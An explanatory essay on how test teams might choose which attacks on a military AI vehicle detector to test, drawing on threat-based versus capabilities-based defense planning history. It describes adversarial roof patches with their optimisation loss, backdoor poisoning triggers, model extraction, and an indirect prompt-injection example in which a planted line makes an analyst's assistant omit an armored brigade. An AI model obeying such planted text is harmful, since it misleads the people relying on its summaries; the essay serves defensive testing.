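# Capabilities-Based and Threat-Based Planning as Rules for Choosing Which Attacks on Military AI to Test

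## The choice a test team faces

Suppose an armed force wants to fly drones that find vehicles using a machine-learning model, a program that learns its task from examples. The model draws a box around each car or truck in the drone's video. Analysts act on the boxes, and a weapon system may too. An enemy that wants the model to miss vehicles has many ways to attack it. It could cover a truck's roof with a printed pattern, tamper with the training images, or replace the model file. Before the drone enters service, a test team tries attacks like these and reports how well the model withstands them. The team's test budget, meaning its weeks, staff, range time and money, is enough for only a few of them.

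Defense planners face a larger version of the same problem when they decide which wars to prepare for. In threat-based planning, they prepare for particular enemies and the actions they think those enemies are likely to take. In capabilities-based planning, they prepare, within a budget, for a wide range of things adversaries could do, without fixing on one enemy or scenario. Planners have argued over the two since 2001, when the US Defense Department (DoD) said it would plan for how an enemy might fight rather than for a particular enemy. A test team can likewise choose attacks by what an adversary could do or by what an adversary is likely to do. Which rule is better depends partly on how the attacks work and what each one requires of the attacker.

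The drone is imaginary, but it resembles one in a real program. *SABER*, run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, aims to build a red team (a group that attacks a system as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses) for autonomous ground and air systems that could deploy within one to three years. One of these systems is a drone with a color camera and a thermal camera. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells bidders that the red team will have to consider effects on multiple sensors. That requirement alone adds work, because a pattern that hides a truck from the color camera may not hide its heat from the thermal camera.

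### How developers build a vehicle detector

*Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023), from Sandia National Laboratories, divides development into three phases. Developers first collect and label data. For a vehicle detector, they gather many overhead pictures and have people mark every vehicle in them. Next they process the pictures, for instance by filtering out noise and scaling the values to a standard range. In the third phase, they experiment. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, until the boxes it draws around vehicles closely match the human marks. The developers try different settings and keep those that score best.

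The developers then deploy the trained model by saving it as a file and installing it. The model takes in new video and sends boxes to a database, a screen or another system. Work often continues after deployment, because vehicle types change and the model needs new pictures to keep up.

A model learns to recognize a truck from labeled pictures, not from a written description. It picks up whatever patterns in the pictures happened to go with the labels, which a person might not use at all. Someone can therefore change the model by changing its training examples, or work out which patterns matter and add them to a scene or remove them.

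### Where an enemy can get at it

Few developers build a model from scratch. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked a civilian detector based on YOLOv3, a widely used model. It had been trained first on a general image collection from Microsoft and then on a separate collection of overhead images of cars. A military developer who works this way takes in pictures, software and a partly trained model from outside, and an enemy can interfere with any of them. It can plant altered pictures in an open collection, or attack the supply chain by contributing bad code to an open-source library or tampering with a model that a supplier passes on. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter written for the US Air Force, warns that manipulation of open datasets can be hard to detect.

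An enemy can also affect training data without touching a computer. If developers retrain the detector on battlefield pictures, those pictures include the enemy's camouflage.

Smith and colleagues point out that many systems store a finished model in a file and load it when needed, so an intruder can also replace the file or alter part of it. The intruder might instead change a setting, such as the threshold at which the system acts. This is ordinary hacking, and the National Academies think an enemy's ability to attack the surrounding software and networks may be a larger risk than the newer attacks on the model itself.

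An enemy can alter sensor input without breaking into the system, because anyone on the ground under the drone can change what its camera picks up. The remaining route is to query the model, which means feeding it pictures and seeing its answers to learn how it behaves. This requires an account if the model is a commercial cloud service, and might require a captured drone if the model runs on board.

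### What the attacks do

Most of the vocabulary for attacks on these points appears in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST. It reports more than 11,000 references to the field on one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024, which is one reason no team can try every attack.

Evasion is changing what a deployed model senses or reads so that it gives a wrong output. A crew that fixes a printed sheet to the roof of a supply truck, so that the detector puts no box around it, is carrying out an evasion attack. Woo and Lee's experiment shows how an attacker designs such a sheet. Their detector produces an objectness score, a number for how strongly part of a picture registers as an object. The attacker applies a pattern $P$ to pictures digitally and adjusts it again and again to make this quantity small:

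$$L(P) = \max S(P) + 0.01\,\mathrm{NPS}(P) + 2.5\,\mathrm{TV}(P)$$

The term $\max S(P)$ is the highest objectness score left in the picture, so lowering it makes the detector less likely to report the vehicle. NPS, the non-printability score, penalizes colors that a printer cannot reproduce. TV, total variation, penalizes abrupt changes between neighboring pixels, which keeps the pattern smooth. Woo and Lee printed the resulting patterns on a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 meters for the roof and on strips about 3.2 meters long to lay around the car. Strips on three sides of the car worked best in the digital tests, but the roof sheet was more robust in the physical tests. A test team therefore can't rely on simulation to choose which version to test on the range.

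*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) distinguishes printed-sheet disguises from changes too faint for a person to see and from designs that cover the whole vehicle. The faint changes work well against models that put a single label on a picture, but generally less well against object detectors.

Poisoning is corrupting training data or a model before deployment so that the model later misbehaves. For example, an enemy could slip pictures of trucks into a public dataset, each truck with a small yellow square on its door and no box marked around it. A detector trained on enough of these pictures may find ordinary trucks but miss those with yellow squares, so the enemy could then hide its trucks by painting squares on them. This is called a backdoor, and the square is its trigger. A backdoor is hard to carry out because the enemy has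 to control part of the training data and later the scene as well. It is also hard to test for, because the detector performs normally until the trigger appears, and the National Academies call it intractable to test against all possible triggers. Cruder poisoning makes the model perform worse overall, and routine performance tests are more likely to catch it.

Model extraction is copying a model's behavior or parameters, often to prepare a further attack. An enemy that has captured a drone could run thousands of pictures through it, record the boxes, and train its own model to give the same answers. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that exact extraction is impossible, and that an attacker can at best rebuild a different model that performs about as well. That may be enough for the enemy to design roof sheets against the copy in its own workshop, because attacks built on one model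 often work on another, a property called transferability. The National Academies doubt that attacks needing free access to a model are practical against a well-protected Air Force system, but add that an attacker may develop them on a more accessible model and then use them against the protected one.

Systems built on language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, have a further weakness. The model receives its instructions and the material it reads through the same channel, as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by getting their own instructions into that text. In the indirect form, a third party hides them in material that the system will later read. For example, if an assistant summarizes foreign web pages for intelligence analysts, an enemy could plant a page with a hidden line telling the assistant to leave out any mention of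 a certain armored brigade. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have already made language models suppress sources in this way. The drone's vehicle detector takes no text, so its testers don't need to test for prompt injection.

### Capability, intent, likelihood and consequence

Adversary capability is what an attacker could do, given its access, knowledge, skill, money and time. Vassilev and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for what the attacker controls, such as training data, the model, its source code, its inputs during use, or a channel for queries. They class knowledge separately. Woo and Lee assumed a white-box attacker, which knows the model completely. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's inner workings. Testers can choose how much the attacker knows. DARPA intends to give its red team different amounts of information about the systems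 under test, to find out how much access matters.

Intent is what an attacker wants or has decided to do. An army may be able to poison an image collection but have no plan to do so, because camouflage nets and smoke work well enough.

Likelihood is the chance that an enemy will use a given attack against the system over a stated period, such as its first year in service. It depends on intent as well as capability, so an attack that every enemy could carry out may still be unlikely. Likelihood is also different from the chance that the attack succeeds, since an enemy might try a crude disguise every day and fail every time. The test measures the chance of success, but the team has to estimate likelihood before it knows any results.

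Consequence is the harm that follows if the attack works, and it depends on the mission. The National Academies observe that in surveillance it may be better to find as many targets as possible, even with more false alarms, while a system that picks targets for weapons may need to be right about the ones it reports. A roof sheet that hides a truck therefore does the most harm in surveillance. A decoy that makes the detector report a bus as a tank could do far more harm when the system is picking targets for weapons. Vassilev and colleagues define risk as a measure of both how much an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be.

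Defense writers use "capability" for what the enemy can do, but also for what their own side can do or the equipment that lets it. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020) uses "defense and intelligence capabilities" to mean American systems that need protection. The National Academies' chapter uses the word for both the warfighter and an adversary. Here, "capability" on its own means the enemy's, since that is the relevant one for choosing attacks.

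### Two instructions to the team

Under threat-based planning, the team tests the attacks that the drone's enemies will probably use. It first names the enemies that the drone is likely to meet. For each attack, it estimates the chance that one of them will use it and the harm that would result, and it may combine the two into a single number for ranking, called a likelihood-consequence score. It then tests the attacks in order of priority until the budget runs out. This requires information about what particular enemies have done before, what they own, and what they are trying to achieve.

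Under capabilities-based planning, the team instead tests what attackers could do. It begins with a capability ceiling, a stated upper limit on the attacker's access, knowledge and resources. It might assume an attacker with one captured drone, ten engineers and a year to work, but nobody inside the developer's company. The team lists the attacks possible under that ceiling, shortens the list to fit its budget, and spreads its tests across the remaining attacks, with more effort on those that would do more harm. It doesn't ask which country the attacker comes from or whether anyone has decided to attack. It mostly needs to know about its own system and the state of attack techniques. Smith and colleagues give similar advice, recommending that teams prioritize attacks based on the assumed attacker's access to the model and the goals of the assessment.

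Civilian research on car detectors follows something like both rules. *ARMOR* (2026), which also deals with printed roof patches, tests one set of attacks by an attacker who doesn't know the defenses, because that setting is the most practical for the attacker. It tests another set designed with knowledge of the defenses, because that setting is the hardest for the defender. The split is similar to the one between threat-based and capabilities-based planning, though practical is not quite the same as probable, since an enemy may ignore an easy attack.

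For the drone, both instructions will lead a team to test some of the same attacks. A printed roof sheet is cheap and an enemy with trucks to hide has good reason to try one, so it belongs on either list. The lists differ on attacks like the yellow-square backdoor. Suppose intelligence officers have seen no sign that any likely enemy tampers with image collections. A team that tests what the enemy will probably do puts the backdoor far down its list, unless the harm is great enough to outweigh the low chance. A team that tests what the enemy could do considers only whether an attacker under the ceiling could get altered pictures into the training data. If the developers used an open collection, the attacker may well be able to, and the team would then spend part of its budget on the backdoor instead of on more days testing roof sheets.

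## Enemy capabilities and enemy intentions in military intelligence

Long before 2001, military officers argued over whether to plan for what an enemy could do or what it would probably do. By the 1930s, the US Army and Navy were teaching commanders to base plans on an enemy's capabilities and to distrust guesses about its intentions. These commanders already knew which enemy they faced and had to use the forces they had. In 2001, the Pentagon instead used the word "capabilities" for a way to design future forces without naming an enemy.

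### The commander's estimate

The rule was part of a procedure called the estimate of the situation, which a commander worked through before deciding what to do. The Army set it out as a form in its *Staff Officers Field Manual: The Staff and Combat Orders* (1940). The commander first writes down the mission, then lists every action the enemy is physically able to take that could interfere with the mission, and then lists the possible plans for carrying it out, usually no more than two or three. The commander imagines each plan meeting each enemy action, compares the results, and chooses the plan that looks most likely to succeed.

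An "enemy capability" in this procedure is a particular action, such as an attack on the left flank at dawn, rather than an amount of strength. The definition in the War Department's *Intelligence Procedure in Aviation Units* (1940) covers only actions that could affect the mission or how airmen carry it out, such as intercepting the bombers with fighters or moving supplies before the bombers arrive. One question for commanders in *Intelligence and Reconnaissance*, a chapter of the Army's 1941 operations manual, is when and under what circumstances the enemy could carry out each action.

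Suppose a colonel has to hold a town for two days. The enemy can attack along the main road tonight or cross the river north of the town by noon tomorrow. If the colonel puts every gun on the road, he will stop an attack there but lose the town to one across the river. If he keeps a third of his guns by the river, he can probably hold against either. Even if he feels sure that the enemy prefers the road, the Army's rule doesn't let him leave the river crossing off the list of possible attacks for that reason.

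The Army did let a general's intelligence officer, known as the G-2, rank the enemy's possible actions by probability, but the G-2 had to justify the ranking. Under the *Staff Officers Field Manual*, the justification usually has to be firm information about where the enemy has put its troops. In exceptional cases, the G-2 can rely on a thorough knowledge of the enemy's tactics, recent conduct, national psychology and commander. It isn't enough that the G-2 would choose an action in the enemy's place, or that the ground favors one kind of attack.

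### Why officers distrusted intentions

Under an earlier doctrine, officers first worked out the enemy's mission and then deduced from it what the enemy would do. According to an unnamed contributor to the CIA's internal journal *Studies in Intelligence* (1956), the Army dropped this method after the First World War because officers thought it involved too much clairvoyance and came close to urging commanders to guess the worst and stake everything on the guess. Just before the Second World War, an instructor at the Army's Command and General Staff School settled the argument with the example of Alexander von Kluck, a German army commander in 1914. Von Kluck had changed his mind four times in one day and issued three different orders, so even an officer who knew his intentions perfectly in the morning could have been wrong by the afternoon.

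The Naval War College's *Sound Military Decision* (1942), a handbook first published in 1936, raises the same worry in more general form. Intentions and probabilities change, so a commander who considers only what the enemy seems likely to do will overlook other things it can do. Even a captured plan may not hold, because the enemy can adopt a new one. And if a commander deduces the enemy's mission wrongly, everything based on that deduction is unsound. According to the Army historian Mike Bigelow, Edwin Schwien, who taught at the Army's school in the 1930s, argued that war would become pure gambling without information on enemy capabilities.

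The Naval War College still wanted commanders to think about the enemy's aims. A commander could use them to shorten the list of enemy actions only if the evidence was good, and had to keep any action that might be feasible. The commander then ranked the remaining actions from most to least likely, placing the more dangerous action higher when the order was in doubt.

### When the list gets too long

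A commander who takes the rule literally may soon have too many enemy actions to consider, and a government has far more. The historian Abbot Smith, writing in the same 1956 issue of the CIA journal, pointed out that Britain could conquer Iceland, which would affect American security. US analysts ignored the possibility because the conquest would serve no known British aim in peacetime.

Abbot Smith wanted analysts to cut each list to between two and half a dozen actions. They could drop an action if it would do little harm. They could also drop it as improbable if it conflicted with the foreign government's aims, if its leaders were politically or psychologically unlikely to do it, or if its disadvantages to them would be too great. He made an exception for the gravest actions. He thought it highly improbable that Soviet leaders would knowingly risk a general war with the United States,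 but no estimate of the Soviet Union would leave out their ability to fight one. He also warned against confidence in judgments of character, since few people had expected Tito, Yugoslavia's communist leader, to turn against Stalin.

He separated gross capabilities, which are what a country could do if nobody opposed it, from net capabilities, which are what it could do against opposition. The Soviet army might have had enough men and supplies to spread across an undefended Western Europe and still have failed against the armies there. A list of gross capabilities can therefore make an enemy look more dangerous than it is. The unnamed contributor disliked the two terms, arguing that a capability only makes sense under stated circumstances. But he or she agreed that analysts need to know about their own side's forces before they can predict what an enemy would achieve.

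Colonel Sanford Kirtland, whose 1954 Air War College thesis the journal reviewed, had a different objection. He argued that a country can prepare for everything an enemy could do only if it is much stronger than the enemy, and he thought the United States no longer was. The unnamed contributor replied that a weak commander can still use the list to find the plan that would turn out least badly. That is true when choosing one plan for a battle, but it is less help to anyone dividing a fixed budget, including a test team, because spreading the money over every possible attack may leave too little to deal with any of them.

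The contributor nevertheless accepted that estimates should cover intentions, and proposed adding a separate paragraph to the form to give the evidence for any intention or state that there was none. A commander could then distinguish facts about enemy forces from judgments about enemy intentions. Estimates of capabilities also need regular updating. By June 1944, the Germans had far fewer ways to oppose the Normandy landings than anyone could have predicted in September 1943.

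### Singer's formula

In 1958, the political scientist J. David Singer combined the two ideas in an expression that resembles later scoring formulas for cyber and AI risk:

$$\text{perceived threat} = \text{estimated capability} \times \text{estimated intent}$$

Singer was describing how governments come to feel threatened, which is different from how much danger they are in. The two factors have no natural units, but because they are multiplied, the result is near zero if either factor is. Britain's nuclear weapons don't alarm Americans, who see almost no hostile intent behind them. A militia that hates a distant country but cannot reach it isn't much of a threat either.

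Planners have to treat an unknown factor differently from one that is near zero. Suppose capability and intent each run from 0 to 1, and perceived threat is their product. If an enemy's capability is 0.8 and its intent could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, the perceived threat lies between 0.08 and 0.72. A planner who enters zero for intent because spies have found no evidence of it would calculate no threat, when it could be as high as 0.72. If capability is only 0.02, the same range of intent gives a perceived threat between 0.002 and 0.018, so finding out more about intent matters much less.

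A planner who knows nothing about intent could also give every enemy action the same value for intent. The ranking would then depend on capability alone, which is close to what the Army and Navy taught in the 1930s.

The formula works best if people can estimate capability and intent separately, but Singer doubted that rival governments do. Each tends to treat the other's weapons as evidence of hostile intent. If estimated intent rises in proportion to estimated capability, a government that doubles its weapons appears four times as threatening, even though its rival has learned nothing else about its intent.

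Estimating capability alone also has limits. Saperstein (1994), in *Mathematical Modeling of the Effects of "Capability" and "Intent"*, observes that the usual mathematical models of arms races track the growth of military capability but can't represent the change from peaceful competition to war. Newer models add a measure of how friendly or hostile countries are to each other, which stands for intent.

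### The most likely and the most dangerous action

Modern US military staffs still make the long list of things an enemy could do, but they concentrate on the most likely and the most dangerous, and describe at least those two in detail. The commander typically builds the main plan around the most likely action and prepares a fallback for the most dangerous. In the colonel's case, the road attack might be the most likely and the river crossing the most dangerous. He would put most of his guns on the road, hold some back near the river, and send scouts to watch for a crossing.

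Studying both the most likely and the most dangerous enemy actions keeps an improbable disaster in view, whereas a score combining likelihood and consequence might rank it last. But two actions may be too few. Suppose an enemy has three options, with chances of 60, 35 and 5 percent, which would do 2, 6 and 10 units of harm. The first is the most likely and the third is the most dangerous. Multiplying chance by harm gives 1.2, 2.1 and 0.5, so the second option has the greatest expected harm, and a staff that studied only the other two would miss it.

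Planners can also build their whole plan around the enemy's most dangerous possible action. The unnamed contributor to the CIA journal quoted an officer who taught his subordinates to choose the plan with the best chance against the enemy's most dangerous capability. The contributor objected that this rule assumes the enemy will use that capability, so it still relies on a guess about intentions.

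### A surprise attack and a missile gap

In 1973, Israeli military intelligence relied on the theory that Egypt wouldn't choose to go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria wouldn't fight without Egypt. In early October, its analysts saw both armies massing near the front lines, but they explained the Egyptian build-up as an exercise. On October 5, the day before Egypt and Syria attacked, the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, still rated war as unlikely.

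An Israeli commission of inquiry later criticized the analysts for clinging to their theory. Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, had settled for a limited war that didn't require long-range bombers. His troops would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land under cover of antiaircraft missiles. An analyst listing what the Egyptian army could do that October should have included a canal crossing, whatever Sadat seemed to want.

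American analysts had made something like the opposite mistake in the late 1950s. According to a 1958 national intelligence estimate, the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capacity to field 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Politicians and journalists warned of a "missile gap". In September 1961, after satellites had photographed Soviet territory, a new estimate put the force at 10 to 25 launchers. The Soviet Union may well have been able to build hundreds of missiles, but its leaders had decided against deploying its clumsy first model in large numbers. The 1958 figure was a poor guide to the danger because it described only what Soviet factories could produce.

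The 1976 "Team B" exercise is a less clear case of the same mistake. The CIA let a panel of outside experts under the historian Richard Pipes reassess Soviet strategic aims using the agency's intelligence. The panel complained that CIA analysts concentrated on weapons they could count and neglected Soviet intentions, which the panel considered aggressive. It suggested that the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was less than half that. Singer worried that governments infer intent from weapons, and the panel's overestimate shows that a belief in hostile intent can also inflate an estimate of weapons.

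### What each error costs

Underestimating a danger can lead to losses within hours. Most of Israel's reservists hadn't reached the front when the 1973 attack began, and more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war. Planners can also miss the years when the danger would have been easier to deal with. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo suggests that the twentieth century might have looked very different if British leaders had understood the scope of Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s. They couldn't have learned much from a list of German capabilities at the start, because Germany's army was still small when Hitler took power.

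Overestimating a danger does less harm at any one moment than underestimating it, and the waste is easier to miss. Money that a government spends on defenses against missiles nobody has built isn't available for anything else, and a rival may see the preparations as a threat and arm in response. False alarms also make people slower to believe the next warning. In the spring of 1973, Israel paid to raise its readiness for an expected Egyptian attack that didn't come. Zeira had called war unlikely, and being right then made him harder to challenge when he said the same in October. On a fixed budget, exaggerating one danger can leave a planner underprepared for another.

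## The 2001 shift from named enemies to capabilities

People who order ships, aircraft and tanks often don't know which enemy the equipment will be used against, because it may still be in service decades later. For almost forty years, the Pentagon dealt with this uncertainty by choosing one very demanding enemy and building forces that could fight it. In 2001, it announced that it would plan around capabilities instead of named enemies.

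### One enemy to stand for all the others

Paul Davis, an analyst at the research institute RAND, wrote *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002) for the office of the secretary of defense. In it, he traces the old method to Robert McNamara, who became secretary in 1961. Under McNamara and his successors, planners picked a bounding threat, one very demanding enemy or scenario, hoping that forces able to meet it could meet everything else. They described it in one or two point scenarios, each a fully specified war with a named enemy, place, warning time and forces. Whatever the services needed to win those wars became the requirement.

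Davis calls this a trick, but one that served reasonably well for many years. Secretaries of defense knew they would use the forces in wars that looked nothing like the scenario. It worked because the Soviet Union was huge and challenged the United States all over the world, on land, at sea, in the air and in space, so preparing to fight it meant buying some of almost everything.

The method depends on a strong assumption. Suppose planners score every enemy from 0 to 10 on each thing that makes it hard to fight, such as the size of its forces or how little warning it gives. Write $d_i(E)$ for enemy $E$'s score on difficulty $i$. An enemy $B$ bounds all the others only if

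$$d_i(B) \ge d_i(E) \quad \text{for every difficulty } i \text{ and every enemy } E.$$

Davis drew a chart to compare the Soviet Union, hostile regional states and terrorists on axes like size and lack of warning. The Soviet Union had very large and capable forces, but it avoided risks, American analysts probably understood its war plans fairly well, and an attack would probably have come with some warning. Terrorists have small forces, but their tactics are unpredictable and they have reasons to use weapons of mass destruction. An army that is ready for a large enemy isn't automatically ready for a small one. For example, if one enemy scores 10 for size and 3 for lack of warning, and a terrorist group scores 1 and 9, forces built for the first may be too slow for the second.

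### Two wars after the Soviet collapse

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Pentagon replaced it as the bounding threat with two regional enemies, Iraq and North Korea. Defense Secretary Les Aspin's 1993 Bottom-Up Review based the size of US forces on fighting wars against both at nearly the same time. Schrader, Lewis and Brown (2003) recount in *Quadrennial Defense Review 2001* that Aspin's planners expected the forces for these two wars to be largely sufficient for peacekeeping and interventions as well. Planners had earlier made the same assumption about forces sized to fight the Soviet Union.

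In 1990, General Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested planning for generic wars in the "East" and "West", but Aspin rejected these as too abstract. Davis notes that the Bottom-Up Review warned against treating its two wars as the only ones that mattered, and that people quickly did so anyway.

The assumption soon looked doubtful. By the next review, in 1997, the services were complaining that peacekeeping and other small operations were causing them serious problems, but the Pentagon kept the two-war requirement.

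Davis thinks that, more than a decade before he wrote, planners could no longer rely on a demanding scenario to prepare them for other wars. In the 1990s they made their scenarios demanding by giving Iraq and North Korea larger forces than either seemed likely to have. They assumed that preparing for two wars on different continents against these exaggerated enemies would cover everything else. But a war that is hard in one way is often easy in another. A very large army takes time to assemble, so a scenario that includes one usually allows plenty of warning. The scenarios could also include well-stocked bases near the fighting, which might not exist in another war. Davis answers the common charge that the Pentagon planned for the worst case by saying that its scenarios were severe about some things and very optimistic about others, and that no single scenario can avoid this.

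### What the Pentagon announced in 2001

Congress had ordered another full review of defense strategy for 2001. The Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001) is dated September 30, but officials had largely finished it before the attacks of September 11. In the foreword, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wrote that a central aim had been to move defense planning from a "threat-based" model to a "capabilities-based" one, which "focuses more on how an adversary might fight than who the adversary might be".

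The department made this shift because, it wrote, the United States could not know with confidence which country, group of countries or non-state actor would threaten its vital interests "decades from now". It thought it could still anticipate the capabilities that such an adversary might use. In June, a senior official told the Pentagon's news service that lists of candidate enemies were immaterial, because planners could forecast the dangers without knowing who would pose them. His examples were terrorism, ballistic missiles, cyberwarfare and attempts to keep US forces out of a region (Garamone, 2001, *QDR Must Assess Different Risks, Official Says*). In November, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz said that the United States didn't know who might threaten it, or when or where, but had some sense of what the threat might be and how it would come. He also said that the country couldn't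 possibly defend against every threat (Garamone, 2001, *Wolfowitz Addresses Changing Defense Priorities*).

The department's own evidence only partly supports the claim that capabilities are easier to forecast than enemies. Elsewhere in the review, the department admitted that other countries had surprised the United States by how fast they developed missiles and weapons of mass destruction, and that it probably couldn't predict how quickly others would acquire them. It was more confident about the types of weapon and tactic it would face than about when an enemy would have them or how well it would use them. Such a forecast is more useful for deciding which kinds of defense to develop than for deciding how many to buy and by when.

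The department also kept more of the two-war idea than the new language suggests. US forces would still be able to defeat attacks in any two theaters at overlapping times, and to win decisively in one of them, if necessary by occupying the attacking country or replacing its government. The department now wanted a range of capabilities that would work in many kinds of war, rather than forces tailored to Iraq and North Korea in particular. It also counted homeland defense, forces stationed abroad and smaller operations when deciding how large its forces should be.

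To help decide between these demands, the department introduced a framework with four kinds of risk:

| Kind of risk | What might go wrong |
|---|---|
| Force management | The services can't recruit, train, equip and keep enough good people |
| Operational | Forces fail in a war or other crisis in the near term |
| Future challenges | The department hasn't invested in what it will need against later enemies |
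| Institutional | Poor management wastes money and effort |

The June official complained that planners had concentrated almost entirely on operational risk. He wanted leaders to weigh all four kinds of risk against one another. Under future challenges, for instance, the department counted it as a risk to reject a new technology merely because no current enemy required it. It also pointed out that an enemy with chemical or nuclear weapons is very dangerous however many troops the United States sends, so better defenses may reduce the risk more than a larger army would.

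Under this framework, officials assessed how well the department could do its own jobs and described the results in words. They judged that the existing force faced "moderate" operational risk overall, and high risk if certain wars and smaller operations coincided. They didn't publish a probability for each enemy action or a formula for trading one kind of risk against another, so the framework differs from the likelihood-consequence score a test team might use to rank attacks.

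### From a list of wars to a list of missions

The department had set a direction but left the method for later. Davis offered a method. He defines capabilities-based planning as planning under uncertainty to provide capabilities suitable for a wide range of challenges and circumstances, "while working within an economic framework". The capabilities he means are American, not an enemy's. Davis insists on the economic framework because planners who prepare for everything would need an unlimited budget.

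His procedure begins with a long list of plausible wars, which planners identify by little more than a name. His own list has 15 entries, including a North Korean invasion of the South, a Russian invasion of the Baltic states, a Chinese attack on Taiwan and an American attack on drug lords in Latin America. Some entries are generic, such as the "next Kosovo", which avoids naming a particular country as an enemy. In others, such as a war between India and Pakistan, he leaves the American role uncertain. He assigns no probabilities, because the list is only meant to stretch the planners' imagination.

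Planners then look for missions that recur across the list and need attention from senior leaders. Davis calls these operational challenges and suggests seven for forces sent abroad, including halting an invasion quickly, destroying mobile missile launchers, and stopping a massacre in a small conflict. He leaves out anything the services will do well without prompting. It would be silly, he writes, for a secretary of defense to spend time urging the Air Force to control the sky. He also wants each challenge to describe a result, such as "halt an invasion within 100 kilometers," rather than a means, such as "buy more aircraft," which might not be the best way to achieve it.

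The third step is to vary the circumstances of each mission. Davis sorts them into six groups:

- the political setting, including allies and the amount of warning
- each side's aims and strategy
- the size and type of the forces
- how well the forces actually fight, given their training and morale
- terrain and weather
- other assumptions, such as how fast an army moves or how well weapons work in the confusion of battle

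The definition of success can vary too, since halting an army eventually is much easier than halting it at once. Every combination is a separate case, and Davis calls the full set of cases the scenario space. It may contain thousands or even millions of cases. A point scenario is just one of them, and planners may have described it in great detail without learning anything about similar cases.

Davis compares capabilities-based planning with aircraft design. Designers of an airliner can't know every route it will fly, so they consider the range of speeds, loads and conditions it must handle. Thinking about specific cases still helps, because a designer who has thought about deserts is more likely to make sure that a helicopter's blades can survive blowing sand.

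### Halting an invading army

Davis's main example is an armored invasion across open desert, which American forces try to stop with aircraft and missiles before it advances 100 kilometers, about the depth of Kuwait. An army that meets little resistance on the ground can cover 40 to 100 kilometers a day, so the defenders may have less than three days.

He and his colleagues ran a model over many combinations of circumstances and found that a few variables accounted for most of what mattered. A simpler formula shows how these variables work together. Let $V$ be the army's speed in kilometers a day and $T$ the number of days before American forces can attack it, because they first have to deal with its air defenses. Let $Z$ be the number of armored vehicles they must destroy before the army stops, $N$ the number of aircraft or equivalent missile launchers, and $k$ the number of vehicles each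 destroys in a day. The army then travels roughly

$$D = V\left(T + \frac{Z}{kN}\right)$$

kilometers before it halts. The table uses values from Davis's example, with 200 aircraft that each destroy four vehicles a day. Each row after the first makes one circumstance worse.

| Case | Speed (km/day) | Delay (days) | Vehicles to destroy | Distance (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 35 | 1 | 1,000 | 79 |
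| Faster army | 70 | 1 | 1,000 | 158 |
| Stronger air defenses | 35 | 5 | 1,000 | 219 |
| Larger or more determined army | 35 | 1 | 3,000 | 166 |

Only the favorable case meets the 100-kilometer goal. The formula overstates the distances a little, because in Davis's model about a dozen more aircraft arrive each day, but he also concludes that the goal is feasible only if several things go right together.

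A planner with a single scenario could easily miss this. Someone who had studied only the favorable case would think the existing force was good enough, while someone who had studied only the case with stronger air defenses might ask for more aircraft. Even an unlimited number of aircraft would fail in that case, because the army covers 175 kilometers in the five days before anyone attacks it. The defenders would have to suppress the air defenses sooner, fire from beyond their reach, or slow the army by bombing bridges and other bottlenecks. Davis also draws attention to command. If a headquarters takes a week to organize itself after the invasion starts, the aircraft may not be much use in the days that matter.

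The calculation also includes enemy morale. Davis assumes that a division has about 1,000 armored vehicles. A poorly motivated army of five divisions might stop after losing 20 percent of its vehicles, while a determined army of two divisions might go on until it had lost half. In both cases, the loss is 1,000 vehicles. Davis treats the enemy's determination as another variable instead of trying to predict which army will turn up.

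In the fourth step, assessing the options, planners find out where in the scenario space each possible purchase or reorganization would turn failure into success. Davis applies the idea to a proposed strike force that could deploy at very short notice. In a standard scenario with plenty of warning, such a force might shorten the enemy's advance slightly. It is valuable mainly because it would let the United States intervene successfully in many cases where US forces would otherwise arrive too late.

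### Choosing within a budget

Planners can't decide how much to buy from an assessment alone, even a thorough one, because every force does well in some cases and badly in others. They also have to decide how much of the scenario space is worth paying to cover. The United States, for example, keeps enough aircraft and paratroopers to drop a brigade but not a division. According to Davis, officials had trouble thinking of circumstances that would call for a larger drop, and the extra capacity would have been expensive.

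Davis rejects multiplying each war's estimated probability by its harm as a way to decide how much defense is enough, because the probability of a war depends partly on what planners buy. A low probability may result from a working defense, so it can't by itself show that the defense is unnecessary. Suppose an invasion has a 1 percent chance of happening each year while American forces can defeat it, and would have a 10 percent chance if they couldn't. A planner who sees only the 1 percent may decide that the forces are a waste of money and disband them, which would make the invasion ten times as likely.

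Davis does use probabilities in places. He mentions the rule of thumb that an attacker who outnumbers a prepared defender by three to one has roughly an even chance of winning, while an attacker who wants a high probability of success needs about six to one. The chance of winning a battle once it begins is easier to study than the chance that a foreign government will start a war.

For the final choice, he suggests treating the options as a portfolio. Planners score each option from 0 to 10 in several categories, weight the categories, and compare the result with the cost. In an invented example, he gives two classes of conflict weights of 1/3 and 1/6, and gives 1/4 each to managing the force and to influencing allies and enemies. A package of small bombs scores 7, 5, 5 and 7, so its overall score is

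$$\frac{7}{3} + \frac{5}{6} + \frac{5}{4} + \frac{7}{4} \approx 6.2.$$

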